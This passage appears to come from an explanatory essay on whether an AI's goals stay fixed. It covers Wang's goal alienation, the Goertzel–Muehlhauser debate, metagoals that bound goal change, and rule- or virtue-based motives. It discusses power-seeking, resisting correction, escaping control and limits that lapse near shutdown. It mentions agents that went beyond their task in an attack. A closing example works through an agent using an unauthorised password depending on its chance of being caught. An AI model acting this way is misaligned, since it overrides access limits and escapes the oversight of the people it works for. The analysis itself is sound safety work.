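Pei Wang, who also works on general AI, describes a more ordinary way for goals to change. In *The self-organization of goals*, part of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he distinguishes *original* goals, which come from outside the system, from *derived* goals, which the system adopts as means to the original ones. His own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), may keep pursuing a derived goal after the original goal is gone, or even when doing so interferes with the original goal. Wang calls this *goal alienation*.

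Suppose an office assistant has the goal of keeping the office running. It believes that this requires paper, so it adopts a second goal of keeping the cupboard full. When the office stops using paper, the assistant may keep ordering more. A fixed-objective agent would stop, because paper no longer served its one goal. The assistant resembles a rat that has pressed a lever 500 times and keeps pressing out of habit, but unlike the rat, it can still find new ways to reach its outdated goal, such as switching to another supplier when one runs out.

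Wang thinks this will happen in any intelligent system with limited knowledge and resources. Remembering why it adopted each goal would take too much effort, and a goal that has lost its original purpose often serves another one later. As a check, NARS pursues a newly derived goal only if the result still looks desirable given the other goals it has considered. This reduces conflicts, but it doesn't keep derived goals consistent with their source.

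Benign original goals therefore can't guarantee benign behaviour. Wang doesn't want to prevent alienation, because he thinks a system that derived only provably consistent goals would have no intelligence, and he attributes people's enjoyment of art and games to alienation. He concludes that designers must pay attention to a system's experience as well as its original goals. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) also recommends giving a system several separately specified goals, some precise and some vague.

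Goal alienation could also lead to the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. A system might start gathering computing power because its tasks need it, then keep gathering it as an end in itself after its original goals no longer require it. Keeping those original goals modest therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent power-seeking. But each alienated goal came from an earlier goal and a belief, so engineers who kept a full record of these changes could trace it back, even if the system no longer stored that history.

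### The dispute over fixed goals

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable agent has reason to protect its goals from change. Goertzel debated this in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle hardly matters. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice. On this view, a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi.

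Muehlhauser asked why a system would judge its final goal stupid and change it, given that keeping the goal would help to achieve it. A commenter added that some people happily devote their lives to mathematics like pi. Goertzel's thesis requires that something in the system other than the goal can change the goal. Self-organisation could do this in the systems he wants to build, but other people may still build systems in which nothing else can change the goal.

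They also disagreed about instrumental convergence. Goertzel accepted that some means would help with a wide range of goals, but not that many AI systems would therefore seek them. He thought this would follow only if something like natural selection produced the systems. Muehlhauser answered that planning is enough, because a system that plans for a final goal will include whatever helps to achieve it. Muehlhauser is right about systems that plan freely for a lasting goal, but Goertzel doubted that advanced AI would be like this. He thought that calling a superhuman mind an optimiser might be like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what people do.

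Goertzel (2015), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that competition might favour systems whose goals change. Suppose one AI will create only successors that share its utility function, while another will create whatever successor is most powerful. The second has more designs to choose from, so it should usually win. But if this is right, competition would also tend to remove any concern for people that limited a system's choice of successors.

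Goertzel agrees with Bostrom that an AI free to modify itself will probably abandon the goals it started with. But he disagrees that human extinction is the likely result, because AI systems that people build and teach aren't random samples of all possible minds. His objection, like Thorstad's, weakens arguments based on counting possible goals, but it doesn't show what the systems would come to value.

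People can reason about what an agent with a fixed goal will do, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares did. But if the designers made a mistake in the goal, the agent will pursue the wrong goal with all its ability and have reason to resist correction. A mixed system, whose goals can change, has other needs to satisfy, so it may never push one goal to an extreme, but it may also turn into something nobody planned for. Goertzel writes that an open-ended intelligence may drop a goal it has long cherished, seemingly all of a sudden.

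Goertzel concedes that this limits prediction. An observer can often look back and identify goals that such a system was implicitly pursuing, but it will generally be impossible or impractical to say in advance what goals it will seem to have after an episode of self-transcendence. A goal that an observer can identify only in hindsight describes the behaviour without predicting it, like the utility function of the twitching robot, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether next year's version of the system will be safe.

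Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than their arguments. He believed that an OpenCog system would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could defend only the weaker claim that it might.

### Goals about how goals change

Goertzel proposes keeping a changing system under some control with *metagoals*, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. He doubts that making part of a system unchangeable would work, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, or the system would persuade or bribe someone to alter them. He is equally doubtful about guardrails and about using one AI to watch another, and wants metagoals to be part of how the system thinks.

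The simplest metagoal tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last. If *G*(*t*) stands for its goals at time *t*, *N* for the time between checks, and *d* for the difference between two sets of goals, the system should ensure that

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*))

for some *c* less than 1. If *c* is 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the next must be smaller than 0.9, the one after that smaller than 0.81, and so on. The changes die away, but together they can add up to almost 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The goals would settle, perhaps a long way from where the designers started them. If *c* were 0.5, the total would stay below 2.

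Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep causing small changes, but he argues, without claiming a full proof, that the system would still approach the same stable pattern from any starting point. He relies on the *contraction mapping theorem*, which shows that if a process always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, every starting point leads to the same final state.

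However, the metagoal only slows each system down and doesn't bring different systems closer together. Two systems could obey it perfectly and still settle on very different goals, one kind and one cruel. If the theorem did apply to the whole system, the designers would be worse off, because the system would eventually end up with the same goals whether they had given it good ones or bad ones.

Mikeda and Goertzel set a looser condition for their chat agent. If *F* is one update of its goals and modulators, then for any two states *x* and *y*

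*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*) + ε.

Suppose *c* is 0.5, ε is 1, and two copies of the agent start 10 units apart. After one update they are at most 6 apart, then 4, then 3, and the bound approaches 2. This bound stops a small disturbance from growing into a large difference in behaviour, which would make the agent easier to predict from one exchange to the next. It doesn't show whether both copies approach a good state.

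Another metagoal, *moderated goal evolution*, limits how much goals may change in a given period, but not how much they may change in total. A limit of one unit a week would still allow 52 units of change in a year, and Goertzel accepts that goals may evolve radically. People would at least have time to notice and respond, as long as the system obeyed the limit and they could measure its goals.

A system that searches for safe changes to itself has to predict what its altered versions would do. Goertzel infers that it would have reason to remain simple enough to understand itself. But a system much more intelligent than people could understand itself and still be too complex for people to understand.

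He lists seven ways in which his argument for stability could fail. For example, the metagoal may have too little influence, rare events may cause huge changes, or the measure of difference may miss what matters. Self-modification could also create processes that the metagoal doesn't cover, and he sees much the same weakness in unchangeable parts.

He also suggests a hybrid metagoal, which would let the system set these limits aside and change itself more adventurously if it couldn't otherwise survive or grow. A system that people were about to switch off might be in that position, so the limits could lapse when people most needed them.

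### Rules, roles and virtues

The second family of designs changes the kind of motive the system has. A person may return a lost wallet because it is the honest thing to do, without calculating which action would produce the most honesty in the world. Someone with *consequentialist motivation* chooses actions for their expected results, and might keep the money to fund a campaign for honesty. The argument from instrumental convergence applies to the campaigner, because money and power help with campaigns. It applies much less to the person who returns the wallet, since more power wouldn't make that act more honest.

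Peli Grietzer, who also worked on the study of the maze-solving network, claims in a related essay, *After Orthogonality* (2026), that rational agents act from practices, not from final goals. A practice such as mathematics or medicine has its own standards for good work. For example, faking a proof might help mathematics by winning it funding, but it would be bad mathematics, so a person acting from the practice wouldn't do it. On this view, what agents aim at can't be separated from how they act. Goertzel quotes a similar remark by Weinbaum, that competence and goals evolve together.

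Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in 2025 that an AI doesn't have to share people's long-term aims to be safe, as long as it rejects *rogue* options, such as escaping its developers' control. Similarly, an accountant may think a client's plans are foolish and still not steal their money. If AI systems could have this sort of motivation, developers wouldn't need to specify a perfect goal for the whole future. But the AI would have to reject rogue options extremely reliably, since one successful escape might cause a disaster.

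### Whether such motives would hold

Consequentialist motives might displace the others. An AI that does useful work has to care about results to some extent, and training may reward results much more often than it tests restraint. Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AI would see that it could better achieve its final goals by inventing a way around any hard-wired rules. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents repeatedly recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, which gives some support to this worry.

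One reply is that Muehlhauser's argument assumes that the final goal drives the system and the rules only get in its way. An honest person doesn't usually look for loopholes in honesty, because being honest is part of what they want. An AI that wanted to follow its rules in the same way would have no reason to look for ways around them. This answers the argument in principle, but nobody has shown that training can reliably produce such a motive in a very capable system.

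The exact content of the motive also matters. An AI that wanted as few AI systems as possible to escape might escape to stop two others from escaping. To rule this out, the AI would have to be unwilling to escape even when doing so would prevent other escapes.

Another objection is that virtues don't provide a general way of choosing what to do. Honesty and kindness can conflict when a patient asks about a bad prognosis, and neither helps much in choosing between two suppliers, whereas a utility function ranks every option. Defenders can answer that people manage without a complete ranking, and Thornley's rule for avoiding sure losses suggests that an AI could too. A doctor can settle conflicts between virtues using judgement learned from many cases. But it is hard to predict how that judgement will apply in situations unlike those cases, and a very capable AI might often meet or create such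 situations.

Rules may give more definite answers, but those answers aren't always safe. *Deontology* is the branch of ethics that judges actions by duties and prohibitions. The philosopher William D'Alessandro has argued that AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe. For instance, some philosophers hold that creating a person is wrong, because every life contains some harm and nobody can consent to being born. A powerful AI that accepted this view might try to stop people from having children.

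Designers could add a rule against resisting human control and give it priority over the AI's other duties. That might work, but the safety would come from that rule, not from deontology in general. D'Alessandro thinks designers should favour safety when it conflicts with making an AI moral.

### One task, three designs

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a sales report by noon, but the agent's account can't open one of the files it needs. The agent could ask the manager for access. It has also found a colleague's password in a shared folder but hasn't been given permission to use it.

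A fixed-objective agent whose only goal is to finish the report on time picks the option most likely to achieve that. Suppose asking the manager gives it a 60% chance, because the manager may not reply, and using the password gives it a 95% chance unless somebody notices and stops it. If the risk of being stopped is 10%, the password's overall chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, so the agent uses it. If the risk is 50%, that chance falls to 47.5%, so the agent asks.

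The agent switches from one to the other at a risk of about 37%. An observer who knows its goal, its options and its beliefs about these chances can predict what it will do. But seeing it ask politely under close supervision wouldn't show what it would do unobserved.

Designers could write access rules into the goal, so that finishing a report with someone else's password would count as failure. The agent would then not use the password. But if the designers forgot to rule out using a file that a colleague had left open on a shared computer, the agent might do that instead.

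An agent of Mikeda and Goertzel's kind would weigh its need to be competent against its need to stay within legitimate bounds. In a simplified version, both needs are equally important, and the urge to meet each one is the square of its gap, which is how far the need is from being met. Suppose using the password would open a legitimacy gap of 0.5, creating an urge of 0.25 to avoid using it. Early in the morning, the unfinished report leaves a competence gap of only 0.3 and an urge of 0.09, so the agent asks instead of using the password. By a quarter to twelve, the competence gap has grown to 0.8 and the urge to 0.64, so the agent may use the password.

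To predict this, an observer has to know the current state of the agent's needs, how important each one is, and whether either has changed since the last test. If the agent had also undergone Wang's goal alienation, it might collect the password even when it had no report to write, because passwords had been useful before.

The fixed-objective agent might also switch as noon approached, since the manager would be less likely to reply in time. An experimenter could try to tell the two agents apart by changing the risk of getting caught while keeping the deadline the same. This change should affect the fixed-objective agent more, unless the other agent also takes that risk into account.

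A partly goal-driven agent that firmly followed a rule against using other people's passwords would ask for access, or hand in an incomplete report and explain why, however late it was. The observer would need to know how the agent interpreted the rule, including whether the rule covered the open file. An agent that tried to be a good colleague would probably ask too, but that would depend on what it had learned about how good colleagues behave. If everyone in the office shared passwords, it might see using one as ordinary cooperation.

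A non-goal-directed system, such as a pure predictor, wouldn't try to finish the report. It might estimate that using the password had a 95% chance of working and a 99% chance of breaking company rules, but it wouldn't open the file. If a program took whichever step the predictor rated most likely to finish the report, the program would use the password. If the program instead blocked any step likely to break a rule, like the guardrail in Scientist AI, it would send the manager a request. An observer would have to know what question the predictor was answering, how accurate it was, and what people or software would do with the answer.
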